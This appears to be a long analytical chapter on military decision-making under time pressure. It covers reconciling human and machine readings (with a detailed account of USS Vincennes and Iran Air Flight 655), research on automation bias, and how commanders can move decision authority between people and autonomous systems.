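The case for speed is very strong in defence against ballistic missiles when few friendly aircraft are nearby. The target will hit something within minutes, it is probably what it seems to be, and most checks a person could make would take too long. The defence of Al Udeid came close to these conditions. Most people had left the base beforehand, and satellite images indicated that aircraft had left too, so a mistaken shot had less to hit. Al Udeid is therefore weak evidence for firing quickly in a crowded sky.

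The case for slowing down is usually stronger for strikes on buildings, because a building won't move while staff recheck it and a database mistake can affect many targets at once. Delay can still sacrifice surprise, which is partly why planners before Minab worked to a compressed schedule. But a commander who wants surprise can strike early only the targets that require it and have the rest checked again. Mobile launchers fall in between, since they may leave while staff are checking, and an old sighting may by then refer to an empty field or a different vehicle.

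The two arguments conflict when missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air together. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to Al-Monitor's *Three US F-15s shot down* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Early reports disagreed about which weapon was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* considered a Kuwaiti Patriot more likely, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report whose anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. The incident is therefore poor evidence that automation caused the mistakes, though it is good evidence that such attacks lead people to make mistakes quickly.

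A commander can hold fire on the tracks most likely to be friendly without slowing the rest of the defence. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are agreed routes along which aircraft fly home. A battery could require a second look at anything in a corridor and engage ballistic missiles elsewhere without waiting. This would have been harder in 2003 than it sounds, because the system could display an aircraft as a ballistic missile. The hold therefore has to depend on a track's location as well as how the software classifies it. An enemy can also send a missile down the corridor, and the second look would delay the response to it.

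A commander can also slow down before the fighting starts. On the day the Gettysburg shot down an American jet, confusion began during planning, Marine Corps Times reports. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's air-defence brief, and it had not been circulated to every unit involved. The strike group launched its planned strikes on the Houthis at about five in the afternoon anyway. According to TWZ, a data link for sharing tracks then failed for about three hours, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew had expected. The Navy could choose its own timing until the strikes began, although waiting for an approved brief might have lost it some surprise.

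## Comparing human and machine readings before acting

A pause is useful only if someone checks something during it. Reconciliation, the comparison of human and machine readings, is a way to organise that check. Of the commander's five measures, it deals most directly with mistaken readings, such as when a crew takes a friendly jet for a missile. It can fail if both readings come from the same faulty source, or if people persuade themselves to reject a correct machine reading.

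### The procedure

Suppose the staff at the river have a few minutes to settle whether the vehicle on the bridge is the scout's lorry or the software's launcher. With some invented details, the comparison goes as follows:

1. They confirm that both readings concern the same object, by comparing places and times instead of labels. The scout saw the vehicle on the third span at 10:05, and the software's image shows one at the same spot at 9:50. Unless one vehicle left and another arrived in those 15 minutes, there is only one.
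2. They record the human reading before showing the machine's. An officer who hasn't seen the software's label looks at the image and writes down "lorry, fairly sure". Once she has seen the word "launcher", her answer is no longer independent.
3. Someone reads out the underlying value. "Launcher, 91%" is a conclusion. Behind it are a vehicle 12 metres long, a raised structure at the back, and a radar image taken from the north.
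4. They state what would make each reading wrong. The scout was 900 metres away in haze, and the software could mistake a recovery crane for a raised launch tube. Both answers suggest a closer look at the back of the vehicle.
5. If time runs out, they apply a rule that the commander set beforehand. Here, nobody fires at anything on the bridge until someone has settled what it is.

The commander chooses the rule by asking which mistake would do more harm. Losing the bridge is worse for her than leaving a launcher alone for ten minutes, so her rule is to wait. A battery facing a ballistic missile may need the opposite rule, which is to accept the machine's reading unless someone disproves it by a fixed time.

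The full procedure takes minutes, but a crew with 20 seconds can still shorten the first and third steps to two questions: "Which track?" and "What is the value now?" Nobody on board USS Vincennes asked these questions effectively in 1988.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Like the Gettysburg, the Vincennes carried the Aegis system. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily, while the crew told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The crew disregarded a correct machine reading, which is the reverse of automation bias.

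The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The crew were already fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired near the ship's helicopter. Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that Captain Will Rogers pursued the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders. When one of the ship's guns jammed, Rogers turned the ship so sharply to aim the other that loose gear fell in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew ran the battle.

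Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared. Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late, four minutes after the cruiser opened fire on the boats.

Times in the table are Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What people said or did |
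|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, with a civilian code | The ship tracks it as number 4474 |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The track number changes to 4131 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Rogers's air-defence adviser announces that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
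| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent reach Rogers late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, above 12,300 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

#### A code from another aircraft

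Aircraft answer IFF queries with coded signals. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner transmitted a Mode III code throughout, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate indicator and associated it with Iranian F-14s.

Investigators concluded that he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His selection followed the airliner, but the area the device was querying stayed near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its reply to the ship. If so, the two codes came from two aircraft and were wrongly attributed to one, an error that the first step of reconciliation is meant to catch.

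The ship's main system held only the civilian code for the track. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, queried the aircraft again after hearing the report and got only a Mode III reply. He still reported it to other ships as an F-14.

#### The descent that never happened

The large screens in front of Rogers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but couldn't show its altitude in real time. Operators read the altitude from small displays on their own consoles and passed it on by voice. According to the US Department of Defense investigation, the figures that reached Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, when the coordinator began to report a descent.

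Rogers's air-defence adviser repeated the report to him. The adviser had the correct altitude on his console but didn't look at it. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them.

The crew also read out the aircraft's true altitude in their radio warnings to it: 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, then 9,000 and 10,000 at 06:52. Anyone who had compared these warnings would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

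These warnings also gave the pilot a same-object problem, because he had to work out that "Iranian F-14" or "unidentified aircraft" meant him. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* cites a Navy report's finding that only one transmission was clear enough to rule out another aircraft. The frigate USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch. Even then, the pilot was probably listening to air traffic control instead of the distress frequencies.

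#### The reassigned track number

The best-known explanation for the false descent is a mix-up of track numbers. Sides, about 18 miles from the cruiser, was tracking the airliner as 4131. When the two ships' computers exchanged data, the cruiser's computer replaced its own number for the airliner, 4474, with 4131. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as track 4474.

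Cox states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of an American jet returning to its carrier. *The Vicennes incident*, a study that re-examined the data more than five years later, calls the transposition of the numbers only "one possible explanation".

The tapes offer some support for the idea that someone used the old track number by mistake. At 06:52 one of the cruiser's operators called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was flying at 448 knots. Two members of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots, although it never flew much faster than 385. But the coordinator who reported the descent remembered the change of number, so he had reason to use the new one. The investigators also found no crossover of tracks in the data link, but they had looked for two aircraft sharing the number 4131, which doesn't rule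 out a person using the old number.

They suggested other causes. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. Navy medical specialists thought stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Some crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft was at that height only while falling after the missiles hit it.

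The track-number theory is plausible but unproven. Whichever explanation is right, requiring someone to read out the current track number and altitude together would have given the crew a chance to find the error.

#### How much a comparison could have changed

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Crowe also told the press that Rogers had permission to fire before hearing of any descent. Crowe thought the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that range, and this one was heading for the ship and hadn't answered the warnings.

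His figure fits the tapes, which record 20 seconds between the last correct report and the turning of the key. Another operator authorised the launch at 06:54:19, so somebody could perhaps have stopped it until about then. That leaves roughly half a minute, enough to read an altitude twice, five seconds apart, but not to do the full five-step comparison.

People who reviewed the same evidence disagreed about whether a correct altitude would have mattered, and nobody could rerun the decision to find out. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's system.

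The crew had more time to check the F-14 label. When they applied it, the system held only a civilian code, and more than three minutes remained before Rogers turned the key. Crowe argued that removing the label would have changed little, because the ship would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and military aircraft can also transmit civilian codes. But if the medical specialists were right, the label influenced how the coordinator read everything afterwards. In that case, an early comparison might also have prevented the mistaken reading that the aircraft was descending, although it could not have changed the pilot's failure to answer.

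### Why USS Sides stayed silent

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, saw the same aircraft and drew a different conclusion. The Cox history says he judged it to be an airliner. By his own account to the U.S. Naval Institute, he judged only that it was no threat, even if it was an F-14. It was slow and climbing, it had no radar switched on, and no F-14 had ever attacked ships in this way.

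Then he heard that Vincennes intended to shoot. He went through his reasoning again and found nothing wrong with it, but decided he must be missing something. The cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team on board, so he assumed Rogers had better information. He said nothing, and was still looking for his mistake when the missiles hit.

Two of Carlson's own crew told investigators that they had recognised the code of a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. One said they had reported it to the ship's tactical action officer, who didn't recall this. Carlson learned of it only after the shootdown. Aboard Vincennes, an officer stood up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the exchange apparently ended there.

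Carlson wasn't a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* describes his unusually open criticism of the cruiser in a naval magazine. But the 1988 investigation had already recorded that he judged the aircraft wasn't a threat, and he gains nothing by admitting that he kept quiet.

Deferring to the better sensor was reasonable in general, but it left Rogers without a second reading when he needed one. A commander can prevent this by ordering units to report a conflicting reading and the reasons for it, even if they think another unit has better equipment. Carlson could have done this in one sentence: "Sides holds 4131 climbing through 7,000, no radar emissions, assessed non-threat."

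### What the Navy tried afterwards

The shootdown led the Navy to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its laboratory used six workstations to simulate the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype set of displays for senior officers in such a centre. Baseline tests had indicated that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly.

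One display plotted an aircraft's altitude against its range, so a climb appeared as a rising line. Another listed the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, and the assumptions behind each view. The displays therefore did part of the third and fourth steps of reconciliation automatically.

Eight expert teams worked through simulated scenarios using their existing system, with or without the prototype. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats, and exchanged fewer messages to clarify the situation.

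These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and they don't establish that the displays would have saved Flight 655. Defending against real threats is a different outcome from holding back against a harmless aircraft. The reason for the drop in clarifying messages is also unclear. The display may have answered people's questions, or they may have stopped comparing their readings because everyone was looking at the same picture.

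TADMUS also produced critical-thinking training, which Cohen, Freeman and Thompson described in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998). Officers learn to build a story that explains what a contact is doing, test it against conflicting evidence, evaluate the assumptions they need to keep it, and plan for being wrong. In one exercise, they imagine that a crystal ball has shown their assessment to be false, and they have to explain the same evidence in another way.

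The crew of the Vincennes could explain away each piece of evidence that the aircraft wasn't an F-14 when they considered it on its own. A fighter can transmit a civilian code, keep its radar off and fly along an airliner's route. The training teaches officers to reconsider an explanation that needs many such excuses, after first checking whether they have time. In tests, naval officers who had taken the training noticed more conflicting evidence than those who hadn't. Nobody knows how well the habit would hold up in combat.

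### When two readings share a source

Three others on the Vincennes supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Basic probability theory shows how much independence matters.

Suppose that before any report there is a 20% chance that the vehicle on the bridge is a launcher, which is odds of 1 to 4. The scout and the software each report "launcher" 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A report changes the odds as follows:

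*new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if it is a launcher ÷ chance of the report if it is not)*

One report multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, which makes them 2 to 1, or 67%. A second, independent report multiplies them by 8 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

Suppose the second observer sometimes repeats the first, perhaps because he has already seen the label. If he copies half the time, he agrees with the first report 90% of the time when there is a launcher (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 55% of the time when there isn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). His agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

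| Chance that the second reading copies the first | Probability of a launcher when both agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 67% |

If the second reader copies the first reading half the time, the second reading adds nearly two-thirds less than it would have if made independently. If both readings come from one source, as they apparently did at Minab, the second adds nothing.

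If the second observer instead says "not a launcher", the probability falls from 67% to 31%, whether he never copies or copies half the time, because a copied reading can't disagree with the original. A dissent therefore deserves more attention than another endorsement. The officer who stood up on the Vincennes was only suggesting a possibility, but he was giving Rogers the most informative kind of report available.

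A staff can ask each person how they know what they claim, and keep asking until the answers lead to a sensor, a witness or a database. If two claims come from the same source, the staff should count them as one piece of evidence. Two AI models trained on the same images may also miss the same things, even if different companies built them.

### Thinking before seeing the machine's answer

The second step of the procedure is meant to prevent copying, and some experimental evidence suggests that it helps. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about food with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These arrangements reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation.

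Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A headquarters that adopts the step should therefore expect complaints, and some officers will probably write down a first answer without much thought.

People can still abandon a correct recorded answer after receiving wrong advice, as some of the pathology experts tested by Rosbach and colleagues did. The written record at least makes the change visible, so somebody can ask what new evidence justified it.

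Training also matters, though a little of it may do harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after receiving advice attributed to an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so trained crews may respond differently. The results are still a reason not to assume that a short familiarisation course makes an officer a better judge of the machine.

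### When the machine is right

The main objection to forced comparison is that people who must produce their own reading may cling to it and overrule a machine that was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments, gives this objection some weight. Combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

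The arithmetic explains why. Comparison improves accuracy only if

*machine errors that people correct > correct machine readings that people overrule*

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 machine readings, correcting half of the errors but wrongly overruling 4% of the correct readings. If the machine is right 80% of the time, they fix 100 errors and create 32, so accuracy rises to 86.8%. If it is right 95% of the time, they fix 25 and create 38, so accuracy falls to 93.7%. With the more accurate machine, equally skilled reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct readings to overrule by mistake.

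However, a commander can't simply exempt reliable machines from comparison. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), an article by a US Army War College researcher, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to it. If they also lose the skill to judge its output, they will be less able to catch the rare error.

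It is better to limit the reasons for which a person can overrule a machine reading. For a measured quantity such as altitude, a person should need another measurement or a known fault, not just memory or a colleague's shout. For a classification such as "launcher", a trained observer with a clear view may have good grounds to disagree. This rule would have favoured the machine's reading on the Vincennes, where people overruled a correct altitude without comparing it with anything. It wouldn't cover a fault nobody knows about, such as the one in the Gettysburg's IFF system.

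A commander can also let a human objection to the machine's reading stop a shot but not trigger one. Mistaken objections then cause delays or missed targets, which may be acceptable at a bridge but may not be against an incoming missile.

### Facts, forecasts and plans

Reconciliation works best on questions whose answers someone can look up or observe. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph that develops the article's argument, uses a model that identifies a tank as its standard example. An operator can check the sensor data to see whether the object is a tank. If the model keeps getting tanks wrong, engineers can retrain it, and users can judge from its record whether to trust it.

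When a commander has to choose, there is no known answer against which to check a plan or a prediction, such as whether an enemy battalion will attack tonight. Even the result may not show whether the choice was sound, since the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call questions with a right answer "puzzles" and those without one "mysteries", a distinction Pfaff borrows. More data can solve a puzzle, but a staff that treats a mystery as a puzzle will keep asking for certainty it cannot get.

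The staff then have to read out assumptions rather than a value, and ask what each forecast implies they could soon observe, rather than which forecast is true. Pfaff imagines armoured vehicles in a valley, spread too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other, and revise their view as evidence arrives.

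The brigade at the river could do the same. If the software predicts an attack at the ford tonight and the intelligence officer expects the enemy to stay put, the staff can agree that bridging equipment moving forward before six o'clock would support the software's prediction. Meanwhile, the commander can choose a deployment that would be acceptable whichever forecast is right.

Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and data by its "fit" with its surroundings. He asks whether the arrangement represents the situation intelligibly, produces plausible explanations, and improves with feedback. These are sensible questions for a staff to return to over weeks, but they are less useful to a commander who has an hour to choose between two plans, because the article sets no threshold for adequate fit.

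A single word can also involve both kinds of question. Calling an aircraft "hostile" classifies it, but also partly forecasts what its pilot will do. The Vincennes crew could have checked the altitude and the code in seconds, but no instrument could have measured the pilot's intent. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect an attack until proved otherwise, and that the proof never came. A pilot who probably never heard the warnings could hardly have supplied it in under four minutes. When a reading depends on intent, the rule set in advance for when time runs out may decide the outcome, so the commander should choose that rule as carefully as the checks that come before it.

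## Moving decision authority to another person or level

A rule for what to do when time runs out is useful only if somebody has the authority to apply it. At the river, the artillery officer can see the launcher, the engineer knows how much blast the bridge can take, and division headquarters may know that the relief column has turned back. The brigade commander can transfer a decision to whichever of them is best placed to make it. But a transfer takes time and can leave people unsure who decides.

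### Four moves between people

She can move a decision in four ways:

- Raising it takes it to a higher commander. The brigade asks division before it fires on the bridge.
- Delegating it gives it to someone nearer the events. The company commander at the western ramp decides when to fire across the river.
- Giving it to a specialist puts it with the person who has the relevant expertise. The engineer may forbid any shot that could weaken the bridge.
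- Requiring two people to agree means that neither can act alone. American crews who control nuclear missiles on land work in pairs for this reason.

All four move authority between people, whereas taking a function away from a machine is part of fallback.

Responsibility is harder to transfer than authority. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. If the engineer wrongly permits a shot and the bridge falls, the brigade commander still has to answer for it, because she chose him and set his limits.

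Access to information is also separate from the authority to decide. The *Executive Overview* of NATO's SAS-085 report on command and control (C2) agility describes C2 by who holds the right to decide, who interacts with whom, and how information is distributed. An engineer who has the authority to forbid a shot but can't see the bridge has to guess. Without that authority, an engineer who sees the bridge can only object. Aboard the Truman, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks on the display, but the battle watch captain failed to order a hold.

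### Instruments that armed forces already use

Air-defence commanders can change a crew's authority to fire by changing its weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. If crews are at "weapons free", a commander can therefore withdraw their authority to fire at unidentified aircraft with the two-word order "weapons tight".

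Weapons hold might not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because it allows firing in self-defence and the Patriot crew thought they were defending themselves. After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed a stricter rule that moved even the decision to fire in self-defence to a higher level.

Command by negation is a US Navy practice in which a subordinate tells the senior commander what he is doing and carries on unless she forbids it. If she reserves approval instead, he has to wait until she agrees. Command by negation depends on her having enough time to assess the action. If she needs 40 seconds to understand a proposed shot but hears about it 20 seconds before launch, her right to forbid it gives her little control.

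### Withholding only what cannot be undone

A strike involves several actions, and the commander doesn't have to keep or give away all of them. She can delegate the reversible ones and withhold the others:

| Action at the river | Can someone reverse it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look at the vehicle | Yes | The drone operator |
| Aim the guns at the bridge | Yes | The artillery officer |
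| Send the reserve battalion south | Until ten o'clock | The operations officer, but only the commander may let it go on after ten |
| Fire on the bridge | No | The commander, if the engineer agrees |

Requiring the commander's approval only for the shot saves time as well as reducing risk. Suppose the drone needs four minutes, aiming takes two, and each approval takes one. If the commander has to approve the drone, the aiming and the shot, the guns fire after nine minutes. If she approves only the shot, they fire after seven, and she still has the drone's pictures when she decides.

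An action's place in the table depends on what the machines will do next. Making launchers ready led straight to a launch when the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, so staff should check the current mode before they call an action reversible. Waiting can also be irreversible. An incoming ballistic missile may hit before the commander can decide, so she has to delegate the decision to fire and put her limits into the crew's instructions.

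Commanders can give more people the right to stop an action than the right to start it. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers and found that decisions often moved to people with the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailors on the flight deck were expected to halt operations without asking first if they saw a danger. A mistaken halt usually causes a delay, while a landing on an obstructed deck can kill people.

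### Authority that moves during the work

The carrier researchers watched authority move in real operations, though they did not compare those crews with crews in which it stayed put. A study of a hospital followed such moves from minute to minute. Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, spent over 250 hours watching teams treat about 175 patients at an American trauma centre, and interviewed 33 of its staff. (The lead researcher is Katherine Klein, not the Gary Klein who collected statements of intent.)

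Each team had three possible leaders: an attending surgeon, a less experienced surgeon called a fellow, and a resident still in training. When the researchers asked who led the team, most people named all three, and the rest named one or two. But staff expected only one of them to direct treatment at any moment.

In one case, the attending physician sat about eight feet from a car-crash victim while the fellow, a more junior doctor, led the team. When the patient moaned in pain, the attending went to the bedside and took over, questioning the fellow and ordering tests and procedures. Within minutes he had returned to his chair and the fellow was leading again.

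Senior doctors were more likely to take over when a patient's condition was urgent or unfamiliar. They delegated more when they trusted the junior doctor and were confident they could fix any mistake themselves. One fellow described giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient", which is close to delegating decisions according to how reversible they are. An earlier study of an insurance company, cited by Klein and colleagues, found a similar pattern in the dollar limits on the claims adjusters could settle. Supervisors delegated less when the decision was important and more when they trusted the adjuster.

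The researchers saw few of the conflicts and errors they had expected from so many changes of leader. They credit standard treatment routines, a clear hierarchy, and experienced nurses who would fetch the attending if a resident was going wrong. However, they studied one centre and did not compare it with teams that kept a single leader, so the study doesn't show that changing leaders helped patients. The attending was also the most expert person on the team and could see the patient, advantages that a higher headquarters may lack.

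### What happens when a team changes its structure

Two laboratory studies come closer to measuring the effects of changing a team's structure. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* (2011) studied 93 four-person teams in a command-and-control simulation, comparing those that centralised their decisions with those that decentralised them. Centralising was harder. Teams used to deciding for themselves became less adaptable, as expected under central control, but didn't gain the expected efficiency.

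Moon, Hollenbeck and colleagues also found, in *Asymmetric adaptability*, that the direction of a change matters. Teams that moved from a functional structure to a divisional one performed better than teams that moved the other way, and how well the teams coordinated explained the difference. At the river, a functional structure would have one officer controlling all the drones and another all the guns, while a divisional structure would give each officer some of both in his own sector.

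These results suggest that a commander who doesn't know how much central control she will need should start with more of it and loosen it later. In emergencies, commanders often do the reverse, taking decisions back because they are alarmed. But both studies used simulated tasks, and neither examined the much smaller change of taking back one kind of decision, such as fire onto a bridge, while leaving everything else alone.

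*Asymmetry in structural adaptation* also warns against predicting the effects of a change from studies of teams that never changed. This applies to much of the largest research programme on the subject, by the NATO group SAS-085, because its experiments mainly compared fixed structures. NATO's *C2 Agility* reports simulations on four platforms, in which software agents carried out tasks using one of several approaches to command. These ranged from "conflicted", in which organisations barely coordinate, to "edge", in which decision rights are spread very widely.

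On one of the platforms, ELICIT, participants typically pool scattered facts to work out the details of a planned attack. Manso, a member of the group, found that more networked approaches produced more shared information and awareness, and more coordination without orders. However, "coordinated" command, the middle one of the five approaches, achieved the most for the effort participants put in. Spreading authority and information further improved understanding but took more work per result, and a headquarters short of time has to find time for the extra work.

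The group also examined eight historical cases, including the Rwandan genocide and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, to see whether organisations noticed that their approach no longer fitted and changed it. This question is closer to the one a commander faces, though the group's judgments were qualitative and made with hindsight. NATO concludes that no single approach suits every mission, and that commanders have to recognise when circumstances change, identify a better approach and manage the transition. But in its model of how organisations mature, NATO assumes that they can switch perfectly, which the laboratory teams couldn't do.

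### When machines take over part of the decision

Decision authority can also move without anyone ordering it. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano argue that as machines become more autonomous, people exercise their authority earlier, when they design, program and authorise the systems. At the first of their five levels of autonomy, software collects data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. By the fourth, the system selects and carries out actions within defined missions, and people exercise their authority mainly by designing and authorising the system. Authority is then spread among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a result.

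An engineer who sets the software to hide every vehicle it identifies with less than 80% confidence influences all later decisions, but the authority to order a strike stays with the commander who uses the software. She can't reconsider the engineer's choice during a fight if she doesn't know he made it. To avoid this, she can treat important settings as decisions in their own right, with a named person who may change them and a record of each change.

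Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints at fixed escalation thresholds, auditable decision logs, and more human involvement when the risk is high. They don't say where to set the thresholds, and they report no test of these measures. They also read Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement in every engagement by an AI-based system, which is a stronger requirement than the directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

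Hepworth and colleagues are more comfortable with humans exercising authority in advance. They argue that constant supervision cancels the benefits of autonomy and relies on radio links that an enemy can attack. In their view, commanders should instead give a machine a purpose and limits and let it choose the method, somewhat as they would with a subordinate under mission command, while people remain responsible.

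Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly concealed one. He tells it to report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and to send him a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2% to 3%, so it carries on and reports the delay. Then a fallen tree requires a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and he approves the decision later.

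The story shows what a delegated mission would look like, but it isn't evidence that one would work. The researchers use it as part of their case for revising an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines, upgrading four of the six they consider from "yes and no" to "yes". A story in which the vehicle interprets its orders correctly can't support that change. They accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, and that measuring a machine's understanding is an unsolved problem. Without such a measure, a commander has to set limits she can check from outside, such as time, area and permitted actions.

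### When each move helps

| Move | Helps when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
| Raising | The decision depends on something visible only from above, such as a neighbouring unit's plans | The higher commander sees less, or can't answer before the last recall point |
| Delegating | The important facts are local and change quickly | The subordinate can't see the effect on other units |
| Giving it to a specialist | The outcome turns on one technical question | The specialist lacks data, or the decision requires weighing very different losses |
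| Requiring agreement | A wrong action is irreversible and delay is cheap | Both people rely on the same evidence, or waiting is itself dangerous |

The main objection to moving a decision up is that a more senior commander doesn't necessarily know the facts. Aboard the Vincennes, the captain relied on spoken reports that were less accurate than his crew's own consoles. A higher commander can also become a bottleneck. If four battalions each send up one decision every four minutes, she has at most a minute for each.

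A good way around this is to refer up only the part of the question that the higher commander can answer better. Division can say whether the column still needs the bridge, while the people watching the vehicle decide whether it is a launcher. Klein and colleagues cite research on a related practice among firefighters, in which people who knew more about a problem could make decisions that would normally belong to someone above them. The researchers called this "authority migrating".

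Requiring two people to agree prevents some wrong actions but also blocks some right ones. Suppose each of two officers wrongly approves 10% of bad shots and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. If they judge independently and both must approve, 1% of bad shots and 81% of good ones go ahead, compared with 10% and 90% with one officer. If the second officer copies the first half the time, 5.5% of bad shots go ahead. The engineer should therefore look at the bridge itself, not just the artillery officer's request.

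### The gap during a handover

During a transfer of authority, both people may think they are in charge, or neither may. In the trauma centre, a senior doctor could take over by walking up to the bed, and one resident said they would just step out of the way. People on a radio net don't have this visual cue.

When two pilots share the controls of an aircraft, one says aloud who is flying and the other repeats it. The brigade commander can do the same by announcing, "From 10:20, the engineer decides on all fire onto the bridge. The artillery officer keeps everything else." The artillery officer keeps authority over fire onto the bridge until the engineer accepts it, and everyone who might fire hears both of them. The engineer also needs to know what is already under way. If the artillery officer approved a shot at 10:19 and the guns will fire at 10:22, the engineer has two minutes after taking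 over to cancel it.

Even this short exchange may take too long. In the earlier air-defence example, the order to cancel a launch arrived with 20 seconds to spare, so a 25-second handover would have lost the aircraft. When time is that short, it is better to leave authority where it is and give its holder the missing fact. If a commander can foresee the need for a transfer, she can tie it to a trigger, so that authority moves without discussion when, for example, the column reaches a certain road junction.

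### When communications fail

If the radio fails, a subordinate working under reserved approvals has to stop, while one under command by negation carries on. The commander should choose between them partly by asking whether stopping or continuing would do less harm if contact were lost. At the bridge, she would rather the guns held fire. A battery defending the column against missiles needs standing permission to keep firing.

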